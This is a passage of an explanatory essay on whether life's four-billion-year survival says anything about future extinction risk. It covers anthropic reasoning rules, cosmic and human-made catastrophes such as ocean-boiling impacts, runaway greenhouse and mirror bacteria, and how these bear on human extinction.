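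Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases, and the online essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* explains both. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if two random picks were made. The first is of a universe, with its whole history, from those that contain observers, according to how probable each one was. The second is of her, from all the observers in that universe, each equally likely to be picked. The self-indication assumption adds that a universe's chance of being picked is also proportional to its number of observers.

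The essay applies the rules to the Cold War. Suppose there is only one inhabited world, and the war had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, each equally likely beforehand. Under either rule, a person who finds herself alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. Likewise, if the Earth is the only planet where life could arise, both rules give the original 52 to 1 for life's survival. Even self-sampling leaves out universes where life died out early, because they have no observers, so few universes with the higher rate remain.

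The rules give different results if vast numbers of planets all share one unknown rate. Even at the higher rate, 1.8 per cent of the planets keep their life, so there are certain to be observers, and all of them see an unbroken record of survival. Under self-sampling, the record therefore favours neither rate. But at the lower rate 52 times as many planets keep their life, so the expected number of observers is also 52 times as high. Self-indication weights the hypotheses by that number, which restores the 52 to 1 ratio in favour of the lower rate.

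| Situation | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Only one planet could have life | 52 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| Many planets, all with the same unknown rate | 1 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| Many planets, half with each rate | 52 to 1 | 52 to 1 |

In the last row, a random observer is 52 times as likely to live on one of the safer planets, so the rules agree again.

The survival record is therefore uninformative only under one of the rules, and only if planets share a rate. Volcanoes and climates differ from planet to planet, as they did in Tyrrell's simulation. Rönn and Scharf's hypotheses, however, are about life in general and would apply wherever it exists. Because of the selection effect, survival is weaker evidence against their hypotheses than against claims about eruptions.

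In a discussion of Thomas's paper started by Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a reader, Lukas Finnveden, calculated how much of the shadow might return. He imagined two planets that share an annual risk of either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, with observers on both from the start. Someone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 0.5 to 0.39 under self-sampling and to 0.36 under self-indication. Finnveden thinks that adding planets would never make the gap between the two results very large, unless self-sampling counted only the observers who come later. In the history of life, though, nearly all observers do come late, because for most of the four billion years there were only microbes.

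Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, and that the two are equally likely. A person is certain to be among the first billion if only a billion ever live, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance if a trillion do. Someone who learns that she is among the first billion should therefore favour the smaller total by 1,000 to 1 and expect humanity to end soon. Self-indication removes this conclusion because it favours the trillion by 1,000 to 1 before she learns her place in the order, which leaves the two totals equally likely afterwards. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) likewise finds that the argument disappears if people treat themselves as random members of all the observers who might exist. But the same rule would make an astronomer nearly certain, before collecting any data, that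 the universe is crowded with observers.

Thomas would rather not rely on either rule. He thinks people should normally match their confidence to the known chances. It would be strange if we had to work out how many people would be born as a result of a coin toss before we could say how likely the coin was to land heads. He expects this step to be controversial. It seems right for eruptions and asteroids, where the chances are ordinary physical ones, so we can keep the 52 to 1 figure for them. It is less clear that the step works for a law that would govern life on every planet, since we have seen only one example.

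### Evidence from the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that would differ between a safe universe and a dangerous one even if only survivors could collect it. Their hardest case was vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. At that speed, nobody could see it coming or see places where it has already happened.

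They used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay strikes any given region once every τ years on average, the region is still intact at time t with probability e^(−t/τ). Observers on planets that formed early need their region to have survived for less time, so if decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on such planets. If τ were one billion years, for example, a planet that formed 9 billion years after the Big Bang would be only 1/55 as likely to reach a given age as one that formed after 5 billion. If τ were 10 billion years, it would be two-thirds as likely.

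Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. They didn't need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that unknown affects planets of every formation date equally and cancels out of the calculation.

The method doesn't work for most disasters. The physicist Adrian Kent explained why in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a reply to the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. If a disaster can strike only after a planet exists, as with an asteroid impact, early and late planets have the same chance of reaching a given age, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how often such disasters happen. In the revised version, Tegmark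 and Bostrom thank Kent and use the date only for vacuum decay.

Evidence about other cosmic dangers comes from objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and some stars have survived for more than 10 billion years. Astronomers can also measure the rates of impacts and exploding stars directly.

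Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that a cosmic disaster is highly unlikely to destroy life on Earth in the next billion years, but their bound doesn't quite support this. If τ were at its lower limit of 1.1 billion years, the chance of destruction in that time would be about 60 per cent. The bound does limit the risk to around one in 11 million per century. Thomas thinks they could have set a stronger bound. If survivors may count their own survival as evidence, 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay means that τ is at least 4.5 billion years, with 95 per cent confidence.

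The bound covers only permanent sterilisation by causes whose rate does not depend on human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes, which became possible only when people developed the technology. The bound also doesn't cover a natural disaster that killed every human but spared bacteria.

### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. He assumed that the moment when someone observes it is not special, so there is a 95 per cent chance that this moment falls within the middle 95 per cent of its total lifetime. At the start of that middle stretch 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, and at the end 1/40 remains, so there is a 95 per cent chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

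| | Age so far | Shortest future | Longest future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion years | 103 million years | 156 billion years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 7,700 years | 11.7 million years |

(If *Homo sapiens* is only 200,000 years old, as Thomas assumes, the range is about 5,100 to 7.8 million years.)

Life on Earth cannot last another 156 billion years, because the brightening Sun will probably end it in about a billion years and will swell into a red giant in roughly five billion. Under Gott's rule, the chance that something of age a lasts at least another t years is a / (a + t), which gives life an 80 per cent chance of lasting another billion years. That estimate is too high given what we know about the Sun. The rule also leaves out what we know about human lifespans, so it gives a 100-year-old woman between 2.6 and 3,900 more years.

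The range also depends on what one counts. Suppose about 117 billion people have been born so far and births continue at about 130 million a year. If a person treats herself as a random human, rather than the present as a random moment, the range for humanity becomes 23 to 35,000 years. This is another form of the doomsday argument.

Gott's rule is at most a starting point for someone who knows a thing's age and nothing else. Even so, it does not support the idea that life's long past makes humans safer. Based only on their ages, it puts the chance that life ends in the next century at about one in 40 million and the chance that *Homo sapiens* does at about one in 3,000.

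### What a past rate leaves out

All these methods estimate a rate from the past, and a past rate covers only causes that were at work in the past. Write λ₁ for the combined rate of the old causes and λ₂ for any new ones. The chance that life survives a future time t is

e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t),

and four billion years of survival are evidence about λ₁ alone. Suppose that λ₁ is 0.01 per billion years and that a new technology adds a risk of sterilisation of one in 1,000 per century. The new risk is a million times the old one, yet the fossil record would look exactly the same without it.

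Some of what people plan to do already happens in nature. Before the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in New York started running, physicists considered whether its collisions might set off vacuum decay or produce something that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that these were at least 1,000 times as effective at triggering such a disaster, and so put the collider's risk at no more than one in a trillion per year. Kent replied that, on cautious assumptions, the natural collisions might be only ten times as effective. He also doubted that a risk of one in a trillion was low enough to accept, since the accident would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

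New human activities could also trigger a natural catastrophe. *A Pin and a Balloon* suggests that, if the anthropic shadow is real, people may well live on a planet where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue, and a small disturbance such as human-made warming might trigger it. Thomas's argument removes most of the reason to think the Earth is overdue, but it doesn't show that the planet can withstand a kind of disturbance that has never happened before.

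Physicists built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and biologists first spliced together DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. Our record of surviving the risks these inventions created is only decades long.

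## What it would take to kill everything on Earth

Life's long survival suggests that natural disasters able to sterilise the planet are rare, but it can't show what such a disaster would be like. One way to find out is to work out what would kill the hardiest organisms. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) does this for disasters from space. The researchers wanted to know whether life that has started on an Earth-like planet is likely to last until astronomers look for it.

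### Heating the oceans

"The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events" uses tardigrades as its test case. In the experiments it cites, these animals survived a few minutes at 150 °C or −272 °C, decades at −20 °C, the vacuum of space, and about a thousand times the radiation dose that would kill a person.

Most disasters would leave tardigrades somewhere to live. Dust from an asteroid impact can block sunlight, but volcanic vents on the seabed would stay warm. If the ozone layer disappeared, ultraviolet light would reach the ground but not the deep sea. Even if something stripped away the air, some of the ocean would evaporate and form a new atmosphere with liquid water beneath it. Gamma rays weaken so quickly in water that a burst able to kill tardigrades more than a few metres down would first boil the water above them. Sloan and colleagues therefore concluded that the most likely way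 to kill everything was to heat the whole ocean.

The energy this takes is

E = M × C × T,

where M is the mass of the oceans (1.35 × 10²¹ kg), C is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4,184 joules) and T is the rise in temperature. Each degree takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, so a rise of 100 °C takes 5.6 × 10²⁶. That would only bring the water to its boiling point at the surface. Turning it all to steam would take over six times as much. Sloan and colleagues also assume that all the energy goes into the water and spreads evenly, which makes sterilisation look easier than it is.

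An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg to deliver this much energy. It would be about 120 km across and have more than a thousand times the mass of the one that ended the age of dinosaurs. Sloan and colleagues count 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets that heavy.

A supernova, the explosion of a large star, would have to happen within about 0.13 light years of Earth to kill everything on it. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away and too small to explode. Even if it did, it would warm the oceans by only about 0.1 °C. The nearest star likely to become a supernova is about 150 light years away.

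A gamma-ray burst can do damage from further off because it concentrates its energy in narrow jets. Sloan and colleagues estimate that a burst could sterilise the Earth only from within about 45 light years, and only if a jet pointed at it. They put the chance of this at about 3 in 10 billion per billion years. They put the chance of a passing star pulling the Earth out of its orbit at about 3 in 100 million per billion years, but this might not sterilise the Earth, since heat from the interior could keep the vents going for billions of years without a sun.

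Their summary puts the total risk below 10⁻⁷ per billion years, but their limit for asteroids alone is about 10⁻⁵, so their estimates don't support the total unless it leaves out asteroids. Even then, the estimate for passing stars looks too low, because it uses about a hundredth of the real density of stars near the Sun. The asteroid limit is also uncertain, since it is extrapolated from the craters of much smaller impacts, and one caption gives it for a planet's whole lifetime instead of a billion years. These problems make little difference to people alive now, because a risk of 10⁻⁵ per billion years is one in a trillion per century.

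### Why tardigrades are a poor test

*What Would It Take to Wipe Out All Life on Earth?*, a reply in Smithsonian magazine's Air & Space section, calls these conclusions too optimistic. Tardigrades tolerate extremes best when they are dormant, but they can't stay dormant forever. They also eat algae and other organisms less hardy than themselves, so a tardigrade that outlived its food would soon starve. For life to continue, a set of organisms that can feed, grow and reproduce has to survive.

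This objection is right, and the heat experiments strengthen it. Tardigrades survive near-boiling temperatures only after drying out, which an animal in a warming ocean can't do. Active tardigrades die at much lower temperatures, so the ocean would kill its animals long before it reached 100 °C.

But the microbes that Tyrrell mentioned can grow at up to 122 °C, and many don't need sunlight or other organisms for food. Sloan and colleagues' threshold may therefore be too low for microbes, although it is much too high for animals.

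The reply also warns about secondary effects. Venus may once have had an ocean, and perhaps life, until an impact or huge eruptions set off a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming causes more warming until the water has evaporated. Sloan and colleagues accept that a smaller shock might start something similar on Earth. They think this could lower the energy needed about a hundredfold, but that such an event would still be very rare.

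A hundredth of the energy would correspond to an asteroid about 25 km across. Geologists have found debris from a larger one, probably 37 to 58 km across, that hit the Earth about 3.26 billion years ago, and microbial life recovered. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Sun was about a fifth fainter then and the planet had more room to warm. Venus is uncertain evidence too, since some climate models suggest it was always too hot for an ocean to form.

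### Microbes deep in the rock

Even an ocean of boiling water might not kill all the microbes, because many live far below the surface. Biologists have found one species of bacterium 2.8 km down in a South African gold mine. It gets its energy from hydrogen that forms when natural radioactivity splits water, so it doesn't depend on the Sun. Rock typically gets about 25 °C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so conditions can be suitable for microbes down to 4 or 5 km.

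Rock also conducts heat very slowly. In a time t, heat travels a distance of roughly

√(κt),

where κ is about one millionth of a square metre per second for ordinary rock. That is about 6 metres in a year, 300 metres in 3,000 years and 1 km in 30,000 years. In 1989 the geophysicist Norman Sleep and his colleagues estimated that after an impact large enough to boil away the oceans, the steam would cool and fall as rain within a few thousand years. Microbes a kilometre down would hardly have felt the heat by then, except near the impact itself.

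In 2009 Oleg Abramov and Stephen Mojzsis tested this idea with a model of the heavy bombardment that may have struck the Earth about 3.9 billion years ago. They simulated many impacts, calculated how each heated the surrounding crust, and tracked how much of the crust remained cool enough for different kinds of microbes. They found no plausible bombardment since the Moon formed that would have made the entire crust uninhabitable. Some impacts created new habitats for heat-loving microbes, as hot water circulated through the broken rock.

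The model shows where microbes could have lived, but not whether any did. If early life was confined to a few surface pools, habitable rock elsewhere would not have saved it. Many planetary scientists also now doubt that impacts peaked suddenly 3.9 billion years ago, and if they did not, life had less to survive at that time. Today, microbes live in deep rock across much of the planet, so a disaster would have to reach them there to kill every population at once.

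### Gamma-ray bursts that spare microbes

A disaster far too weak to boil the oceans can still kill most of the animals and plants on land. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, describe how a gamma-ray burst would do this:

1. Gamma rays hit the side of the planet facing the burst, usually for no more than a minute or so. Shallow water or a little soil is enough to block them.
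2. The rays break up nitrogen molecules in the air. The nitrogen combines with oxygen to form compounds that spread around the world and destroy ozone.
3. Without most of its ozone, the air lets in strong ultraviolet light, which harms plants, plankton near the surface and animals that are active by day.
4. The ozone layer recovers in about ten years, but many species have died out by then.

The first step, direct radiation from the burst, is unlikely to kill everything on land. Sade and colleagues used maps of the continents over the past 540 million years to find out how much land a burst could hit directly. Even when the continents were most tightly clustered, a burst from a random direction had only about a 6 per cent chance of irradiating 90 per cent of the land. The loss of ozone is more dangerous because it affects both sides of the planet.

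They consider a burst serious if it delivers at least 100 kilojoules per square metre, enough to destroy about 91 per cent of the ozone. They use an earlier estimate that gives a roughly even chance that at least one such burst has hit the Earth in the past 500 million years. Their figures give an average rate of about 1.8 per billion years. Sloan and colleagues' rate for bursts that could boil the oceans is roughly five billion times lower.

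Sade and colleagues think that even these lesser bursts were less of a threat to human ancestors than one would expect from their rate. Those ancestors lived underwater until 350 to 375 million years ago, and later spent a long period, including most of the age of dinosaurs, active mainly at night or in burrows. They were therefore exposed for at most 200 million of the past 540 million years. An average of 0.35 serious bursts would hit the Earth in a period of that length, which gives about a 30 per cent chance of at least one.

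Hiding during the day reduces the danger from ultraviolet light, but animals that do so still need food. Sade and colleagues leave open whether human ancestors would have survived the collapse of their food chains. They think a serious burst today would cause an extinction comparable to the five largest in the fossil record. Microbes in the deep sea and underground would easily survive it.

### Nuclear weapons

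People can do far less damage to the planet than an exploding star can. Nine countries have roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The table compares the warheads' total energy with that of some other events, assuming each warhead releases a megaton, which is well above the real average. It uses Sloan and colleagues' figures for the oceans and the same impact speed for both asteroids.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Ocean warming if all the energy went into the water |
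|---|---|---|
| 12,000 one-megaton explosions | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00001 °C |
| Impact of an asteroid 10 km across | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.06 °C |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs in a year | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 °C |
| Impact of an asteroid 120 km across | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 100 °C |
| Boiling the oceans dry | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | the water turns to steam |

The weapons would release as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in seven minutes. Heating the oceans by 100 °C would take about 11 million times as much.

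Smoke and fallout are greater dangers from a nuclear war than heat. Smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests for years, and fallout could make large areas dangerous. Together they could kill billions of people and many other species, but they would do little to microbes deep underground, which need no sunlight and are shielded from radiation by thick rock.

The palaeontologist David Jablonski, who studies how life recovers from mass extinctions, gave the same answer when an interviewer asked whether people could end all life by using every nuclear weapon. In Salon's *Can humans really extinguish all life on Earth?*, he said there is "not the slightest possibility that we could wipe out all of life" and mentioned microbes under glaciers and a kilometre down in the crust. His remark is not the result of a study, but the energy figures support it for nuclear weapons.

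Salon also interviewed Dominic Evangelista, a biologist who studies cockroaches, which people often expect to survive a nuclear war. He thinks humans could wipe out all 7,000 or so species. Most live in the tropics, many in a single area, and clearing enough forest could destroy them. He also says cockroaches aren't especially resistant to radiation compared with other insects.

### Could greenhouse gases boil the oceans?

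Greenhouse gases heat the oceans by trapping energy from the Sun, so they don't have to supply the energy themselves. The Earth absorbs enough sunlight in about 150 years to heat all its seawater by 100 °C. Normally, it sends the same amount of energy back to space as infrared radiation. A warmer surface gives off more of this radiation, which is the main reason the planet's temperature doesn't rise without limit.

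Water vapour can weaken that safeguard. As the oceans warm, more water evaporates, and the vapour absorbs infrared radiation. If the air becomes hot and wet enough, radiation from the surface can no longer escape directly to space. The planet then radiates only from high in the atmosphere, at a rate that hardly changes as the surface gets hotter. If it absorbs energy from sunlight faster than that, a runaway greenhouse begins, and the surface could eventually exceed 1,000 °C.

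Deep rock protects microbes from a temporary burst of heat, but not from a surface that stays this hot. Heat from the planet's interior has to flow outwards, so the rock below would eventually become hotter than the surface. A runaway greenhouse that lasted for a million years would heat the rock at every depth where microbes now live. The brightening Sun will probably cause a runaway greenhouse in the distant future.

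In 2012 the climate scientists Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson examined whether people could cause a runaway greenhouse effect sooner. They concluded that adding carbon dioxide probably could not start a full runaway, even in principle. But they couldn't completely rule out a runaway or a jump to a much warmer climate, because scientists understood hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

The next year, Goldblatt and other colleagues calculated the limit in more detail. A hot, steam-filled atmosphere would radiate at most 282 watts per square metre but absorb 294 watts of sunlight. The Earth now absorbs only about 240 watts, partly because clouds and ice reflect light. Their result implied that if the oceans turned to steam, they might stay that way under today's Sun. In theory, a large enough increase in greenhouse gases could cause this, but the researchers thought human emissions were probably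 too small.

Other researchers found a wider margin of safety. In 2013 Jérémy Leconte and his colleagues used a three-dimensional model that could include the dry air over the subtropics, through which heat escapes easily. In their model, a runaway began only when sunlight was about 10 per cent stronger than it is now. In 2014 Ramses Ramirez and his colleagues reported that Goldblatt's results implied that a runaway was possible at about 100 times today's carbon dioxide. When they repeated the calculation with what they considered a more consistent method, no amount of added carbon dioxide caused one.

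Even if the less reassuring result is right, ordinary pollution could not cause a runaway. To raise carbon dioxide to 100 times its present level, people would have to put about 90,000 billion tonnes of carbon into the air and keep it there, which is several times the carbon in all the coal, oil and gas thought to exist. The Earth was also more than 10 °C warmer about 50 million years ago than before the industrial era, and relatives of alligators lived in the Arctic, yet no runaway occurred.

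Clouds are still the main uncertainty, because small changes in them can alter how much sunlight the planet absorbs. Even so, burning fossil fuels looks very unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse effect, though much less warming could be disastrous for people.

### Mirror bacteria

An organism that could spread, evolve and escape most natural enemies would be a different kind of threat from bombs and greenhouse gases, which can't reproduce. The main recent example is mirror life, which nobody has made.

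Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution couldn't turn an ordinary bacterium into one, because that would require reversing all these molecules together. We therefore can't infer from life's long survival how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be.

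In 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against doing so. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them at first doubted that the danger was serious, but changed their minds after studying how other organisms defend themselves.

Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria largely with molecules whose shapes fit those of the bacteria's own molecules. Many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium, so an animal's immune system might be slow to detect the infection and unable to respond normally. Plants and insects also seem to rely on matching shapes, though biologists know less about their defences. Small numbers of ordinary bacteria often get into the body through damaged skin or the gut, and the immune system usually removes them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.

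They might also face fewer threats than ordinary bacteria outside the body. The viruses that attack bacteria couldn't reproduce in them, and many microscopic animals and other predators of bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They think medicines could protect some people or crops but could not stop the bacteria from spreading through the wild.

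Much about the danger from mirror bacteria remains uncertain. The British Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) describes a meeting in January 2025 where experts pointed out that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system but also be worse at harming its host. Nobody knows which effect would matter more. The bacterium could also struggle to find food, since many nutrients in nature would have the wrong shape for it. The experts thought that some existing antibiotics could treat infections, but not whole ecosystems.

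Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the long technical report behind the 2024 warning uses "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. This hedging reflects a lack of evidence. Scientists can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but they can't observe how a mirror bacterium would spread without first making one. Speakers at an American workshop in September 2025 also disagreed about the threat, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). They asked whether such organisms could survive in nature, how well they would compete for food, and whether some predators could eat them.

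Scientific and public bodies have nevertheless mostly favoured preventing the creation of mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that "much multicellular life on Earth" could be vulnerable and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* (March 2026) calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and urges governments to agree on limits well before anyone can create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to *Mirror-image life*. The American research organisation RAND published a prevention strategy in July 2026, and RAND's *Mirror Life* describes prevention as the only reliable defence.

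These statements draw heavily on the 2024 analysis, so they aren't independent findings of danger. There is still a case for caution without certainty, because the harm might be irreversible and WHO sees few likely benefits from mirror bacteria that people couldn't get in safer ways. WHO and the UN advisers think the ability to make them is at least a decade away, while the experts at the British meeting leaned towards several decades, so there is still time to prevent it.

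None of these groups predicts that mirror bacteria would sterilise the Earth. The technical report, as quoted by The Debrief, warns that they might drive vulnerable plants and animals extinct and upset the ecosystems that depend on them. Ordinary microbes would probably be much harder to eliminate. They have no bodies for mirror bacteria to invade, so the main threat would be competition for food and space, and mirror bacteria might take a very long time to reach the microbes in deep rock.

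If mirror bacteria somehow replaced every other organism, Earth would still not be sterile, because mirror bacteria would be alive. The line of descent from life's last universal common ancestor would have ended after more than four billion years, but step 3 of the persistence argument would still be true, because it is only the prediction that life will survive.

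## Whether the durability of life protects humanity

Humanity could end in many ways that would leave most other life unharmed, because a disaster could kill every human without reaching the microbes in the deep sea or kilometres down in the rock. It would only have to reach the places where people live, or cut off their food.

The earlier calculation for populations of microbes works for any N separate lineages. If each survives a catastrophe with probability p, whatever happens to the others, the chance that at least one survives is

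1 − (1 − p)^N.

With the same figures as before (p = 0.01 and N = 1,000), the probability that at least one lineage survives is more than 0.9999, and on average ten survive. Yet each lineage still has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. Adding more lineages makes life as a whole more likely to survive but does not improve the chances of the existing ones.

Knowing that life will survive also barely raises the chance that a particular lineage will. Given that at least one lineage survives, the chance that a particular one does is p divided by the expression above, or 1.00004 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

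In reality, lineages that share a food supply or a climate tend to die out together. The table shows what happens if the 1,000 lineages fall into equal groups that each survive or die out as a whole.

| Number of groups | Chance that some lineage survives | Chance that a particular lineage survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (every lineage independent) | 99.996% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 1% |
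| 1 (all share one fate) | 1% | 1% |

If lineages tend to die out together, life as a whole is less safe, but the odds for any single lineage stay the same. Microbes live in so many different ways and places that life today is probably at least as safe as in the top row of the table. Humanity is a single lineage, so the last column applies to it. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and humans may be far tougher than it implies, but evidence of that has to come from facts about humans.

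### Bad genes and bad luck

Nearly all species that ever lived are extinct, and estimates of how long a species typically lasts vary. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives a natural rate of two extinctions a century for every 10,000 vertebrate species. At that rate, a species has a 2 in a million chance of dying out each year and lasts 500,000 years on average. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quote fossil-based extinction rates for mammals that imply averages between about 560,000 and 2.5 million years. For hominins (humans and their closest extinct relatives), they give a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. They note that a constant extinction risk fits most groups of species well, so a species doesn't seem to become safer as it gets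 older.

The palaeontologist David Raup asked in his 1991 book whether species die of bad genes or bad luck. A species with bad genes copes poorly with its ordinary surroundings and loses to its competitors. Raup thought luck mattered more, and that most species die because they meet a stress they never had a chance to adapt to. A species' traits can still decide whether it survives such a stress, but those traits may have evolved for some other purpose.

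For example, almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kg survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Large bodies had served the dinosaurs well for more than 100 million years, but a large animal needs a lot of food, and large species usually have fewer members. When the sky darkened and plants stopped growing, the survivors included small mammals, some birds, and crocodiles, which can go for months without eating. Some larger land animals may have survived too. In 2025 Gonzalo Bravo and his colleagues described *Tewkensuchus*, a large relative of crocodiles that lived in Argentina within a few million years of the impact and probably hunted on land. Either its ancestors were already big when they survived, or they grew big soon afterwards.

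An adult human weighs more than twice the limit. But size mattered largely because of food and numbers, and humans are unusual in both.

### What people have in their favour

In the research review *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat in time to respond. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that humans eat almost anything, which usually protects a species, although their large bodies and slow breeding increase their risk.

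Even very high death tolls fall short of extinction. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, compared a disease that killed 99 per cent of people with an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and thought humanity would almost certainly go extinct in both cases. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that 1 per cent of humanity is still 78 million people, more than the population of the Roman Empire. The survivors would know about crop rotation and good ploughs, and they would inherit vast supplies. Harling agreed that 99 per cent was probably too low to cause extinction. Killing 99.99 per cent of today's 8 billion people would leave 800,000, and even killing 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,000, though these might be too scattered to find one another.

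Shulman's point is most convincing if the killing stops. Survivors of an epidemic would still have their fields, but survivors of a large impact might have to get through years without a normal harvest. Shulman thinks people could do this by eating stored food, drawing energy from the oceans and dead plants, and producing food without sunlight. The world's grain stocks would last everyone only about four months at the present rate of use, but they would last 1 per cent of the population about thirty years if the grain didn't spoil and the survivors could reach it. Harling still thought humans would be unlikely to survive such an impact through biology alone, but accepted that technology could greatly improve their chances.

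People may also need few other species. The conservation group EcoResilience Initiative estimates that between 5,000 and 100,000 species, at most about 1 per cent of the total, could be enough for bare human survival. It multiplied the number of species needed for each essential service, such as pollination, by the number of different habitats on Earth. The calculation is rough, and the group admits that its list of services is incomplete. It also mentions the Netherlands, which is rich although it has lost most of its wildlife, but the country imports a lot of food and animal feed, so its success doesn't show that the whole world could live that way. Relying on few species is also a weakness if a disaster hits them, and most human calories come from a handful of crops.

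### Harvests and trade

The formula for lineages also applies to human communities. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and if these communities' fates were independent, humanity would be nearly as hard to wipe out as life itself. Trade and travel make their fates less independent. A region whose crops fail can buy food from one whose crops haven't, so trade protects people against local disasters. It helps much less when harvests fail everywhere, and a community that relies on imported food may then be worse off than one that always grew its own.

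ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that cities could quickly become uninhabitable if supplies of power and food were cut off. He cites an estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion, mostly through starvation. Another group of scientists expects less smoke and less severe effects. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. He regards total extinction as "a very high bar", even for several catastrophes combined.

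### A disputed crash 900,000 years ago

Human ancestors may once have come close to extinction for reasons unrelated to technology. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that only about 1,280 of their ancestors were breeding at any one time between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The method starts by counting how many genetic variants occur once in a sample of people, how many occur twice, and so on. These counts depend on past population size, so a program called FitCoal looks for the history of population sizes that fits them best.

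Such a small population would have had to last for about 4,900 generations. If each generation had run only a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying out, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than 1 per cent. If the crash happened, these people were either much safer than one would expect for so small a population or very lucky.

Many specialists doubt that the population crash happened. Taipei Times (2023) quoted one scientist who said population geneticists were "pretty much unanimous" in finding the claim unconvincing. The critics accepted that human ancestors might have come close to extinction at some point, but not that anyone could measure it so precisely. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer says that if a change in climate had done severe damage worldwide, the fossil record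 should have more of a gap everywhere. The original team replied that the hominins then living in Europe and Asia may not have been ancestors of people today. If so, other humans were alive elsewhere, and the crash endangered a single population rather than the whole genus.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested the method, FitCoal. They constructed a history with only a mild population decline that produced almost the same counts of variants as the severe crash. From the mild history's counts, FitCoal inferred a sharp crash that hadn't happened. Two other programs, which use more of the information in the genomes, recovered roughly the right history. Deng and colleagues also found it odd that the original team had detected the crash in African populations but not in others, since all of them shared the same ancestors at that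 time. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, report that a history without the crash fits the data better than one with it.

The ancestors of modern humans may not have formed a single population. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* finds that a model fits much better if it includes two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 290,000 years ago, with one contributing 79 per cent of modern ancestry and the other 21 per cent. If so, a method that assumes a single population could give the wrong estimate of its size.

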